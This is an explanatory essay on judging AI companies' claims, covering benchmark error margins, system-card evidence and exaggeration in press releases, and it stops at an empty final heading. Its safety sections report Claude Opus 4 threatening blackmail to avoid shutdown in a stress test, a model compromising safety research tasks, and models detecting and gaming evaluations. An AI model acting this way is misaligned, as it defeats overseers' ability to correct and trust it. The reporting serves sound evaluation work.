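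A tiny lead means little even on a very large benchmark. Claude 3 Opus scored 86.8% on MMLU and the original GPT-4 scored 86.4%, a difference Chan thought probably didn't mean very much. MMLU has about 16,000 questions, but the standard error of the difference is still roughly 0.4 points, as large as the lead.

A few tasks can change a small benchmark's score by many percentage points. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the hardest tier of FrontierMath has 43 problems, two of them public, which leaves 41 for scoring. OpenAI's Astra post first gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 87.8% on this tier, then 78%, then 83%. These match 36, 32 and 34 correct answers out of 41, so the drop of almost ten points came from four problems. Astra's 97.6% matches 40 correct answers, six more than the final Fable figure. That lead is a little over two standard errors, which is fairly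 good evidence that Astra is stronger on problems of this kind.

Outsiders can't tell whether a change in a test score is larger than chance would explain unless the company publishes the number of tasks. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that Astra's system card didn't give that number for the hallucination test, so outsiders couldn't judge the drop from 4.2% to 2%.

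The margin of error also doesn't cover faults in the test itself. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath after an audit addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model's score rose and the rankings stayed similar. The faulty problems had made every model look weaker than it was, so scores from before the correction can't fairly be compared with later ones.

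### Whether anyone has repeated the test

In December 2024 OpenAI said that o3 could solve more than 25% of FrontierMath, when no other available model solved more than 2%. Epoch AI tested the released o3 and published its results on April 18, 2025 (Crouse 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). The model scored about 10%. On 300 problems, the gap between 25% and 10% is about five standard errors, so luck doesn't explain it.

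The two tests differed in other ways. According to BusinessGhana, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said in December that the high score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model used a great deal of computing power on each problem. OpenAI had also published a lower figure then, which matched Epoch AI's result. Epoch AI used an updated set of problems. Candid.Technology reported that Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had since made the model cheaper, faster and more useful for everyday work. The ARC Prize Foundation, testing a different kind of reasoning, also found the released model significantly worse than the December preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*.

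The December score was therefore probably accurate for a model and a setting that customers never got. OpenAI had disclosed the setting, but someone who remembered only "o3 solves a quarter of FrontierMath" would have expected a score more than twice as high as the released model's.

A model that few people can use, such as Claude Mythos Preview, is harder to retest. Anthropic claimed that Mythos was a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathers the public evidence on each skill separately.

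Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks of the ability to exploit software flaws into one index. It found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Some sceptics had found the two models about equal, and Epoch AI traced much of the disagreement to which version of Mythos Preview had been tested. An early version was close to GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic gave to its partners in April was much stronger. Several of the older benchmarks were also too easy to separate the models. Some scores in the index came from the AI companies, so it is only partly an independent check. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests and also reported a step up over earlier models in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

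Anthropic's claim of a "leap" was accurate for exploiting flaws, but the public evidence did not establish one for finding them. Reports of serious flaws from 21 major software organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked networking tool, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it beat the earlier tools. Mozilla, however, rated it as highly as elite human researchers. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

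### Whether the test resembles the use

The AI Security Institute's test could not show whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems, as the journalist Tom Quinn reported. A company needs to know this to decide how urgently to strengthen its own network. Success on the practice networks makes success on a real one more likely, but how much more depends on defences that the test left out.

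Ordinary product claims have the same weakness. Meta advertised that its Llama 4 Scout model could take in 10 million tokens, or pieces of words, at once. According to its launch post, Meta trained the model on texts of up to 256,000 tokens, and its evidence for longer texts included a test of whether the model could find a planted passage. A lawyer might want the model to compare arguments across thousands of pages, which is harder than finding a passage. ITPro reported that Willison also found people could not yet use more than a fraction of the advertised length.

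An average score can also hide poor results on the cases that matter most to a particular buyer. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a study in which open-source models missed about 60% of rare diseases, even when the prompt included the relevant symptoms and signs. The same models may do well on common conditions, which make up most of a general medical test, so a clinic that specialises in rare diseases would learn little from the overall score.

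Chan advises keeping a set of representative problems from one's own work that current models can't solve, and trying each new model on them. Such a set is usually too small to rank close competitors, but it tests the released model on the buyer's own tasks, and the company has had no chance to prepare for it.

### Claims that arrive with a proof

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. Their formulas look almost the same, but there is a fast way to compute the determinant. The proofs show that there is no comparably fast way to compute the permanent, because the number of additions and multiplications must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's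 size. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) noted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs come with versions for the proof checker Lean.

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. Its checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from stated assumptions and results already proved. When a company publishes a proof in Lean, anyone can run the checker on it. The result doesn't depend on the company's reputation, how many model versions or attempts failed first, or how much computing power the successful one used.

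A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the headline, since a correct proof of the wrong statement would also pass. Epoch AI used AI to translate 18 of its 68 Erdős problems into Lean and says the translations may contain errors. It also says that Lean surely has bugs, but expects false approvals to be exceedingly rare. These doubts are much smaller than those about a benchmark score.

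The checker doesn't test whether a result is new. The October 2025 Erdős claim would have passed, because the papers that GPT-5 found did solve the problems. There was little doubt that a proof of VP ≠ VNP would be new, since specialists had been looking for one for more than four decades.

A checked proof also doesn't show how often the model can repeat the result. In Epoch AI's standard test, GPT-6 Astra had one attempt and $300 for each of the 68 Erdős problems, and solved two. With more attempts and larger budgets, it solved three others, at a total cost of over $220,000. It solved one problem in all six attempts and another in only one of three. All five solutions are certainly correct, but "Astra solves open Erdős problems" could describe a success rate of 3% or 7%, depending on the budget. Readers also can't tell from that claim whether Astra would solve the next problem.

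Few capabilities allow this kind of evidence, because few tasks have an exact definition of success that a program can check. Even in mathematics, a proof can become far longer when it is translated into a form that a program can check. The Lean version of the 18-page unit distance proof ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the paper could cite. Hacking comes fairly close to having an exact definition of success. In one benchmark that Epoch AI used, retrieving a secret string proves that a model has broken into a program, but another AI model has to judge whether it used the intended flaw. People would disagree about what a program should look for to check that a model "gives sound medical advice" or "writes code that is easy to maintain".

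Most product claims are also about how reliably a model will work in future cases. The fictional Larch 2 could supply a machine-checked proof that one repaired program now meets its specification. A customer would know this repair was correct, but would still need a well-run test on many bugs to estimate how likely Larch 2 is to fix the next one.

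## Checking a claim that a model cannot do something or is under control

Suppose the makers of Larch 2 also announce that it cannot break into a company's network. One successful break-in would disprove this, but failed attempts cannot fully prove it, because the testers may have written poor instructions, left out a tool the model needed or stopped too early. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the worst behaviour found in a safety assessment is typically only a lower bound on the harm a model could do, so most assessments tend to underestimate the worst case.

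A reader can still tell a well-supported negative claim from a weak one. The system card and the safety framework should between them supply:

1. the threshold that the company says the model has not crossed
2. the test result that would have shown that the model had crossed it
3. the effort that the testers put into elicitation
4. the number of attempts that the model had at each task
5. the reasoning that leads from the scores to the conclusion

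### The threshold and the result that would cross it

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets it if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. "Many" leaves some room for judgment, but a reader knows roughly what would count.

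OpenAI placed GPT-5.5 below this threshold because the model could not, on its own, produce complete working attacks on well-defended real systems. That reason, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), closely matches the threshold. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical. The claim about GPT-5.5 may well have been right, but it did not indicate what OpenAI's models could do a few months later.

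Google DeepMind also sets a lower "alert threshold". A model that reaches it may reach the main threshold before the next round of tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the main threshold. Saying only that it was below the main threshold would be true but would omit this warning.

Companies often state a threshold for dangerous capability without saying what test result would show that a model had crossed it. Stein-Perlman (2025), who runs a website on AI companies' safety practices, reviewed reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. OpenAI had ruled out dangerous hacking ability partly because its models did not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking exercises. Its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI didn't say what score would have been sufficient.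 Google DeepMind's hacking scores were low enough to suggest safety, but it didn't give a cutoff score either.

### How hard the testers tried

Meta concluded from low scores that its models were far from being useful to hackers. Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, letting the model reason in steps and use tools, and the score on one set of tasks rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman adds that the model wasn't dangerous, so Meta's conclusion was right even though its tests didn't support it.

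The easiest way to spot this problem is to compare the result with someone else's on the same test. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.24 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and that the previous version scored 0.21. The evaluation organisation METR had already obtained a score of 0.51 with that previous version, a much larger difference than the one Anthropic found between the two models. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but says there may have been a good reason for the difference.

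Weak elicitation is sometimes acceptable. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* argues that a developer can use easier tests on a model that is far from dangerous, provided it runs the full tests well by the time a model crosses the danger threshold. This argument was a reasonable defence of easier tests for early models, but it is hard to apply to models that their own developers place at or near a danger threshold.

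Outside testers of a public model can also underestimate it by mistaking a limit its developer deliberately added for an inability. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, found that Anthropic had added a background safeguard that lowers performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users.

### How many attempts the model had

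Suppose Larch 2 fails in all 30 of its attempts to break into a practice network. If its chance of success on each attempt is *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰. The highest value of *p* that the test leaves open, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.095.

The test therefore can't rule out a true success rate of nearly 10%. A reader of a system card can get almost the same figure by dividing 3 by the number of attempts. To rule out a rate above 1%, the testers would need about 300 attempts without a success.

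Even a low success rate can matter, because an attacker can keep trying. If Larch 2 succeeds 2% of the time, its chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64.

The company's test would probably have missed this, because a model that succeeds 2% of the time has about a 55% chance of failing 30 times in a row.

Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent. If Larch 2 fails because it lacks one essential piece of knowledge, it may fail all 50 times, and the 64% estimate is too high. The attacker also has to recognise a success. That is easy with a break-in, but finding out which of 50 laboratory protocols works could take months of experiments.

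A published score can depend heavily on how many attempts the model gets at each task. In its only test of AI research ability, Google DeepMind at first gave a model one attempt per task and reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. OpenAI and Anthropic allowed only one attempt at such tasks in the reports that Stein-Perlman reviewed. Anthropic had earlier planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, reasoning that a model with a 10% success rate could probably be improved easily. Ten tries are much better than one for ruling out a danger, though a model with a 10% success rate would still fail all ten about a third of the time.

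### From the scores to the conclusion

A company can publish many test scores without explaining how they support its conclusion, as OpenAI did with the biological tests that Stein-Perlman reviewed. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of the four tests, and did so well on the fourth that the test was becoming too easy to be informative. OpenAI didn't explain why a model with these scores was still short of that threshold.

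Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not consistently or completely help people through the hardest stages of making a weapon. The only scores it published came from six multiple-choice tests, and it gave no human scores for comparison. Anthropic thought Claude Opus 4 might be dangerous. It put Claude Sonnet 4 below its threshold and repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4, but a weaker model could still be dangerous.

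Stein-Perlman describes the examples of poor elicitation as cherry-picked, because companies published too little for a systematic analysis. The review shows that the published evidence left open whether these models were dangerous, not that any of them was.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) more systematically compares each chemical or biological benchmark in three spring 2025 reports, on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the STREAM reporting standard, which McCaslin and Righetti had helped to write. For most benchmarks, two of the three researchers worked independently, then all three settled disagreements. They invited the companies to object before finalising the results.

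The best-reported benchmark at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Claude Opus 4, and 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports of the time, so the typical report was probably worse. Seven of the criteria were not met by any report. No report included an example question, a full account of the elicitation, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed its conclusion about the model's abilities.

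Reed and colleagues also show how much the missing details can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a test of fixing faulty virology experiments, using a version with one correct choice per question. When the test's makers used their recommended version, in which the model must find every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI's identical scores suggested no progress, probably because the easier version had stopped distinguishing between strong models.

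Google DeepMind's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro left out the human scores. When those scores are added, the model beats the experts on three of the six tests and is plausibly level with them on the other three. The experts answered a harder version of one of these tests, so that comparison makes the model look somewhat better than it should.

### System cards in 2026

Reporting has improved since then, at least among the leading companies. The Future of Life Institute compared the documents that nine companies had published on their main models by early June 2026. The table lists the conclusions about chemical and biological danger from the five companies that reported results in any detail.

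| Model | Conclusion | Main reason | Elicitation reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Hard to tell whether it can help make known weapons; cannot help make new ones to the level of the threshold | Strong on published research, weak on new approaches | Extended reasoning, biology tools, version without refusals |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | High, but below Critical | Below preset scores on the laboratory and design tasks most relevant to Critical | Several attempts, tools, version with fewer refusals for outside testers |
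| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Below the alert threshold | Accurate, but not new or complete enough at critical stages | Deep reasoning mode, conversations of several turns |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | High risk without safeguards, moderate or lower with them | Scores too high to rule out a substantial contribution to an attack | Up to ten answers per task, tools, version without refusals |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | No risk level given | Scores similar to those of Grok 4 | Version without safeguards |

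Meta's hacking tests have changed most. The company now gives its model standard hacking tools and reports results for one to 30 attempts. OpenAI used preset scores for GPT-5.5, which also addresses part of the 2025 criticism.

Some conclusions remain hard to check. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.7 could not yet automate AI research partly because a senior officer, after talking to employees and watching their work, judged that the model wasn't close to replacing them. Anthropic discloses this, and daily use may reveal more than a benchmark would, but outsiders can't repeat the observation. None of the companies ran a trial on these models in which some people attempt a dangerous task with the model's help and others without it. None reported an independent review of its tests.

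The institute's letter grades warrant more caution than its descriptions of the cards. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the grades are based largely on public documents, that only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, and that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk.

Companies may withhold some of these details as "infohazards", meaning information that could help attackers. Reed and colleagues suggest two other reasons, which are that elicitation methods can be commercially valuable and that models may train on published test questions. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to withhold the full text of a virology question, and perhaps the most effective prompts, but a poor reason to omit the number of attempts or the score that would have changed the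 conclusion. To protect sensitive details, a company can black out part of an example question, as OpenAI has done, or show everything to an independent expert who then states publicly whether the testing was sound.

The expert also needs enough time and access to find out. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* reports that outside evaluators often get too little time, access and information about the model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the institute that the longest continuous access they had given an outside tester before a release was between two and three weeks. A statement that external experts found no dangerous capability is much stronger evidence if the experts had a version of the model that does not refuse requests and could see its written reasoning.

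### Claims that a model is under control

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta now rely on safeguards as well as on their models' inability to help with biological weapons, so a reader checking a claim that a model refuses dangerous requests needs to know how often it does. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* shows that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts in one of the organisation's tests, whereas the best models refuse over 90%. It also responded correctly to 99% of the safe prompts, so unnecessary refusals were rare.

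A statement about monitoring needs a similar figure. In August 2026, while it was still using Astra only internally, OpenAI said it had "universal monitoring" for risky actions wherever the model worked as an agent. Readers can learn from this how much of the model's activity the monitors cover, but not what share of harmful actions they notice or stop in time. A company can measure both by planting harmful actions and counting how many the monitors catch.

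A system card's headline conclusion can also be more reassuring than the results below it. According to Simula, Anthropic disclosed in its card for Mythos 5 that the UK's AI Security Institute had found the model about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic also disclosed that the model and its safeguards had become worse at blocking malicious instructions hidden in its input. Both results appeared under a reassuring headline, and Simula found a similar pattern in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. Seven times a very small rate may still be small, so readers need the actual rate to judge the risk.

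It is also easy to overestimate the danger shown by tests of misbehaviour. One instance shows that a model *can* do something, but a claim about control depends on how often it *would*. In 2025 Anthropic researchers reported that Claude Opus 4 had threatened to reveal a fictional employee's affair to avoid being shut down. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* recounts that the researchers had deliberately closed off the model's other options until blackmail was its best remaining way to stay running. They replied to critics that the model could still have accepted being replaced, and that they had clearly presented the work as a stress test. The result is good evidence against the claim "our model would never blackmail anyone", but it is little help in estimating how often the model would do so in ordinary use.

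That July, the AI Security Institute criticised many such studies for lacking control conditions that could show, for example, whether a model was simply following instructions. It also noted that several were well designed. Studies need these controls whether a critic is reporting alarming results or a company is reporting reassuring ones.

Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model recognised the test. In June 2026 the lab Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, could tell when they were being evaluated (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. A system card should therefore state how often the model suspected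 a test and whether it behaved differently when it did.

### Missing reports and unreleased models

Many models come with no safety results to check. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 of them and found no safety disclosure at all for 813, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested some of these models privately. Only nine of the 31 had results available by launch, so people were already using the other 22 before they could read about the risks.

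The problem also exists outside China. The Future of Life Institute found no dangerous-capability results for the main model of the French company Mistral. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that almost all leading developers publish scores on capability benchmarks, but the use of responsible-AI benchmarks is not keeping up. American companies have also faced complaints about missing reports. For example, the watchdog group the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI did not publish promised assessments of "loss of control" risks, as Forlini reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026).

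Even if every release came with a full report, the public could underestimate what AI can do, because a company's strongest model may still be internal. A statement that "our released models cannot do this" may be true while employees use one that can. OpenAI's August 2026 announcement about Astra was useful because it told outsiders about a dangerous ability before the model's release. OpenAI is the only company in the Future of Life Institute's comparison that disclosed how its outside tests related to internal use. It said outside testers had finished only after a period of broad use within the company. Even a thorough system card published on launch day comes too late to warn anyone about that period.

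### Research on models that are already out of date

Academic research can offer an independent check on a company's claim that its model cannot do something, but much of that research tests outdated models. Gringras and Salahshoor audited 18,574 papers and measured the lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and sets GPT-5 at 150. Among the 12,668 papers they could place on the scale, the median paper's models were 10.45 points behind the best model available at the time of the test. The gap was growing by about four points a year.

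The size of the gap is less certain than its direction because Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the test dates. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The estimated dates may have been too late, which would exaggerate the gap, or researchers careful enough to record the date may also have chosen newer models.

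The models' settings were often unclear too. Only about a fifth of the full papers on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was on. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a clinical study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small, old model, without reasoning, tools or web search, and reports in its abstract that language models fail at diagnosis. Even if the experiment were sound, a hospital that relied on the abstract could be wrong about the model it was considering buying.

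Before citing a paper as evidence that AI can't do something, a reader can at least compare the model and date in the paper's methods section with the model the claim is about. If the paper tested an older model, the newer one might still fail the same test. Gringras and Salahshoor have built a web tool that takes a paper's identifier and produces an audit report on the paper.

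## Following a claim from the press release into the news

Most people hear about a new model from a news story rather than a system card. If the story exaggerates, the exaggeration may have come from the journalist or the company. Medical researchers have a method for identifying the source, developed using press releases about health research.

### Coding the same claim three times

The method compares a scientific paper, the press release about it and the resulting news stories. Researchers code the main claim in each text, meaning they rate its strength on a fixed scale. If the claim is rated stronger in the release than in the paper, the exaggeration began in the release rather than in the news coverage.

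Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, used a seven-level scale for claims about cause. They applied it to observational studies, which seldom prove that one thing causes another because they record what people do without assigning them to do it. The two lowest levels are for texts that make no statement about a relation or deny that there is one. The other five, from weakest to strongest, are for claims that, for example, wine is "associated with" cancer, is "linked to" it, "might increase" the risk, "can increase" it or "increases" it. The researchers coded the paper's abstract and discussion, and from the release and the story they coded the title and first two sentences, where the main claim nearly always appears.

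Readers did not consistently rank "linked to", "associated with" and "might", so later studies merged these levels. This lowered the measured rate of exaggeration but did not change the main results.

The method uses the paper as the baseline, but the paper itself may be wrong. In one sample of 168 observational papers, about 40% already made causal claims, and a release that repeats such a claim counts as accurate.

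Coding by hand is also slow. Each set of paper, release and stories took Sumner's team three to four hours. *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases* (2021) reports that automating this work was still very challenging, but language models have improved greatly since then.

### Where the exaggeration starts

In an early study of this kind, *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (2012), Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues examined reports of randomised controlled trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance. They searched 70 press releases and the papers behind them for "spin", meaning reporting that plays up a treatment's benefits, intentionally or not. One example is focusing on one subgroup of patients who did well when the trial's main result was not statistically significant.

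Spin appeared in the conclusions of 40% of the papers' abstracts and in 47% of the releases. Forty-one of the trials also had a news story. Seventeen of those had spin in the abstract, and for 16 of them the release and the story had the same spin. Of the 24 trials without spin in the abstract, only three had releases that added it, and all three news stories repeated it. Most of the spin therefore came from the scientists' own abstracts.

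Yavchitz and colleagues also asked assessors to judge, separately from the full paper and from the press release, whether patients should get each treatment. The assessors considered the treatment beneficial in 54% of cases based on the paper and 79% based on the release. Coders agreed only moderately about what counted as spin, so the pattern is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

Sumner and colleagues studied a much larger sample of 462 releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011, along with 668 related news stories. Of the releases they could compare, 40% gave readers more direct advice than the paper did, and 33% made a stronger causal claim. Among releases about animals, cells or simulations, 36% went further than the paper in applying the results to humans. The news usually matched the release. When a release exaggerated its conclusions about humans, 86% of the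 stories did too, compared with 10% when the release didn't. For exaggerated advice, the figures were 58% and 17%.

Three later studies repeated the comparison. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) covered releases from journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*. *Overdreven gezondheidsnieuws* ("Exaggerated health news"; Schat, Bossema and colleagues, 2018) covered releases from Dutch universities and medical centres. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) covered newer releases from the original 20 universities. The table gives the results for causal claims.

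| Study | Stories that exaggerated, if the release did | Stories that exaggerated, if it didn't | Exaggerated releases that got coverage | Other releases that got coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumner and colleagues, 2014 | 81% | 18% | 57% | 50% |
| Sumner and colleagues, 2016 | 80% | 26% | 66% | 49% |
| Schat and colleagues, 2018 | 92% | 6% | 71% | 49% |
| Bratton and colleagues, 2019 | 82% | 16% | 57% | 56% |

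The result for animal research also held up in the 2019 replication, at 72% against 9%, but the result for advice did not. Stories exaggerated advice 49% of the time when the release had done so and 60% of the time when it hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Bratton and colleagues suspect the cause was their definition of exaggerated advice. If a study links chocolate to a lower risk of disease, a responsible press officer may add a warning not to eat too much of it, and the coders would have to record that warning as exaggerated advice.

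These studies are observational. Some papers may be easy to exaggerate, so that a press officer and a journalist would each do it independently. But Schat and colleagues noticed that stories quite often copied the release word for word, which makes independent exaggeration a poor explanation for much of the pattern.

### A trial of edited releases

A better test would be to change some releases at random and compare the news coverage that follows. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) did this in *Claims of causality in health news*, using 312 draft releases from nine UK press offices. They suggested rewording the headline and main claim in one group to match the evidence, using "may" or "might" for observational studies. They suggested adding a sentence to a second group on whether the study could show cause and effect. A third group got both suggestions, and a control group got a trivial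 edit, such as "drink" for "beverage". The press offices could refuse the changes. The researchers then coded 2,257 news stories without knowing which group each came from.

The groups ended up much more alike than planned. Of the 144 releases assigned to rewording, 55 already matched their evidence and 30 made no causal claim. That left 59 to improve, and the press offices accepted changes to the main claim in only 35 of them. Among releases about observational studies, 91% of those in the rewording groups had a cautious main claim in their final version, as did 82% of those not assigned to rewording.

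There are two ways to analyse such a trial, and here they give very different numbers. The as-randomised analysis compares the groups as they were randomly assigned, regardless of what the press offices then did. News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of stories from the rewording groups and 52% from the others, a small but statistically significant difference. The entire difference came from the releases assigned both changes, since the figure for rewording alone was 49%. For the main claims in the stories, the figures were 62% and 60%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

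The as-treated analysis groups releases by their final wording. News headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the release's headline did, and 32% when it didn't. For main claims, the figures were 67% and 39%. However, this comparison is no longer randomised, and press offices that word releases carefully may also deal with more careful journalists.

The two analyses conflict less than they seem to. The share of well-worded releases was only 9 percentage points higher in the rewording groups than in the others. If a well-worded release raises the share of well-worded stories by 28 points, the trial should have raised the share of well-worded stories by 2 or 3 points. The increase was 2 points, but a trial of this size couldn't distinguish that from no effect. The evidence that wording carries over into the news still comes mainly from the observational studies.

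The result for caveats is harder to explain in other ways. When a release stated whether the study could show cause, 20% of the stories included a similar statement, compared with under 1% when the release had none. Journalists almost never add such statements on their own, so those who included one probably got it from the release. The as-randomised figures, 15% and 10%, were again too close to be conclusive. Even when the release had the caveat, four out of five stories dropped it, which is a good reason to put an important limit in the main claim itself and not in a later sentence.

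### Whether exaggeration buys coverage

None of the three UK studies in the table found that exaggerated press releases got significantly more news coverage. This is useful to anyone hoping to reform press releases, because it suggests that press offices could stop exaggerating without losing coverage.

The finding that exaggerated press releases get no more news coverage than others is less firm than it is often made to sound. A difference can fail to reach significance because the sample is small. In the 2014 study, the data for causal claims were compatible with exaggerated releases being covered anywhere from 9 percentage points less often to 22 points more often. The Dutch study did find a significant advantage, with 15 of 21 exaggerated releases getting coverage, compared with 42 of 85 others. All four differences in the table favor exaggerated releases, by 7, 17, 22 and 1 percentage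 points.

A rough pooling of the four estimates, with more weight on the more precise ones, suggests that releases with exaggerated causal claims got about 11 points more coverage, give or take 9. Using the as-treated figures from the Adams trial, where coverage of the two kinds of release differed by only 2 points, lowers the pooled estimate to about 6, give or take 7. A modest gain in coverage is therefore quite plausible, but a large one is unlikely. The results for exaggerated advice are less consistent, and in the journal releases it was associated with 19 points *less* coverage.

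Even if the advantage is real, exaggeration may not be the cause, because press officers may exaggerate most about subjects that journalists like anyway. Bratton and colleagues describe an experiment in which trainee journalists chose which releases were newsworthy when the releases differed only in the strength of the causal claim and the presence of a caveat. Neither difference seemed to affect their choices, which they mostly explained by the appeal of the topic and the size of the audience. Working editors with a page to fill might choose differently, but this is the only one of these comparisons that holds the topic constant.

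There is better reason to think that caveats do not reduce news coverage. Sumner and colleagues combined their university and journal releases in 2016, 996 in all, and found that those with caveats did not get significantly less coverage. In the Adams trial, releases with a statement about causality got more coverage than those without in the as-treated analysis (66% against 52%) and about the same in the as-randomised analysis.

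Having a press release at all seems to matter far more than how it is worded. *Regional disparities in US media coverage of archaeology research* found that US media covered 70% of archaeology papers that had a release on EurekAlert!, a news service for science journalists, and 22% of those that didn't. Some of that gap must come from press offices choosing the most newsworthy papers to promote.

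### Making someone answerable for the release

In *Preventing bad reporting on health research*, an editorial published with the first Sumner study, Goldacre (2014) pointed out that guidelines for press officers and scientists already existed but people routinely ignored them. Goldacre wanted press releases to carry the same professional risks as papers. Each release would name the press officers and scientists responsible. The journal would publish it with the paper, where other scientists could see it, instead of letting it go privately to reporters. If the release misrepresented the research, the journal would print letters and commentaries saying so, as it does for errors in papers.

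Naming the scientists is fair, because they normally approve the release. Sumner and colleagues hold the scientists mostly responsible for exaggeration, but also blame competition between universities and the pressure on journalists to write more in less time.

Sumner's team had put its coding sheets online without naming the worst offenders. Goldacre also suggested that a student could extract the names in an afternoon and publish them, an idea the editorial calls mischievous. Continuing the ranking for two more years could show whether public embarrassment changes behaviour.

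Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, compared press releases from the first half of 2014, before a widely noticed *BMJ* study of health news appeared, with releases from the first half of 2015. Both sets came from the same 20 universities and the *BMJ* itself. The researchers removed references to the year so that the coders wouldn't know which period they were reading. Among releases whose papers had not overstated the evidence, the share making an unsupported causal claim fell from 28% to 13%.

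The sample was only 98 releases, so the plausible ranges are wide, at 16% to 45% for the first figure and 6% to 25% for the second. A roughly comparable figure for 2011 was 19%, so 2014 may just have been an unusually bad year. Bratton and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2014 paper, say that their evidence is correlational and that staff turnover, other criticism of health news or chance could explain the fall. Their evidence does show that releases can be short and readable without a high rate of overstatement.

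Overstatement in the news also fell, from 30% to 20%, but the drop was not statistically significant. That is about what one would expect even if overstatement in the releases causes overstatement in the news. Some stories exaggerate when the release doesn't, and others tone down an exaggerated release, so a change in the releases produces a smaller change in the news.

### When an AI company writes the release

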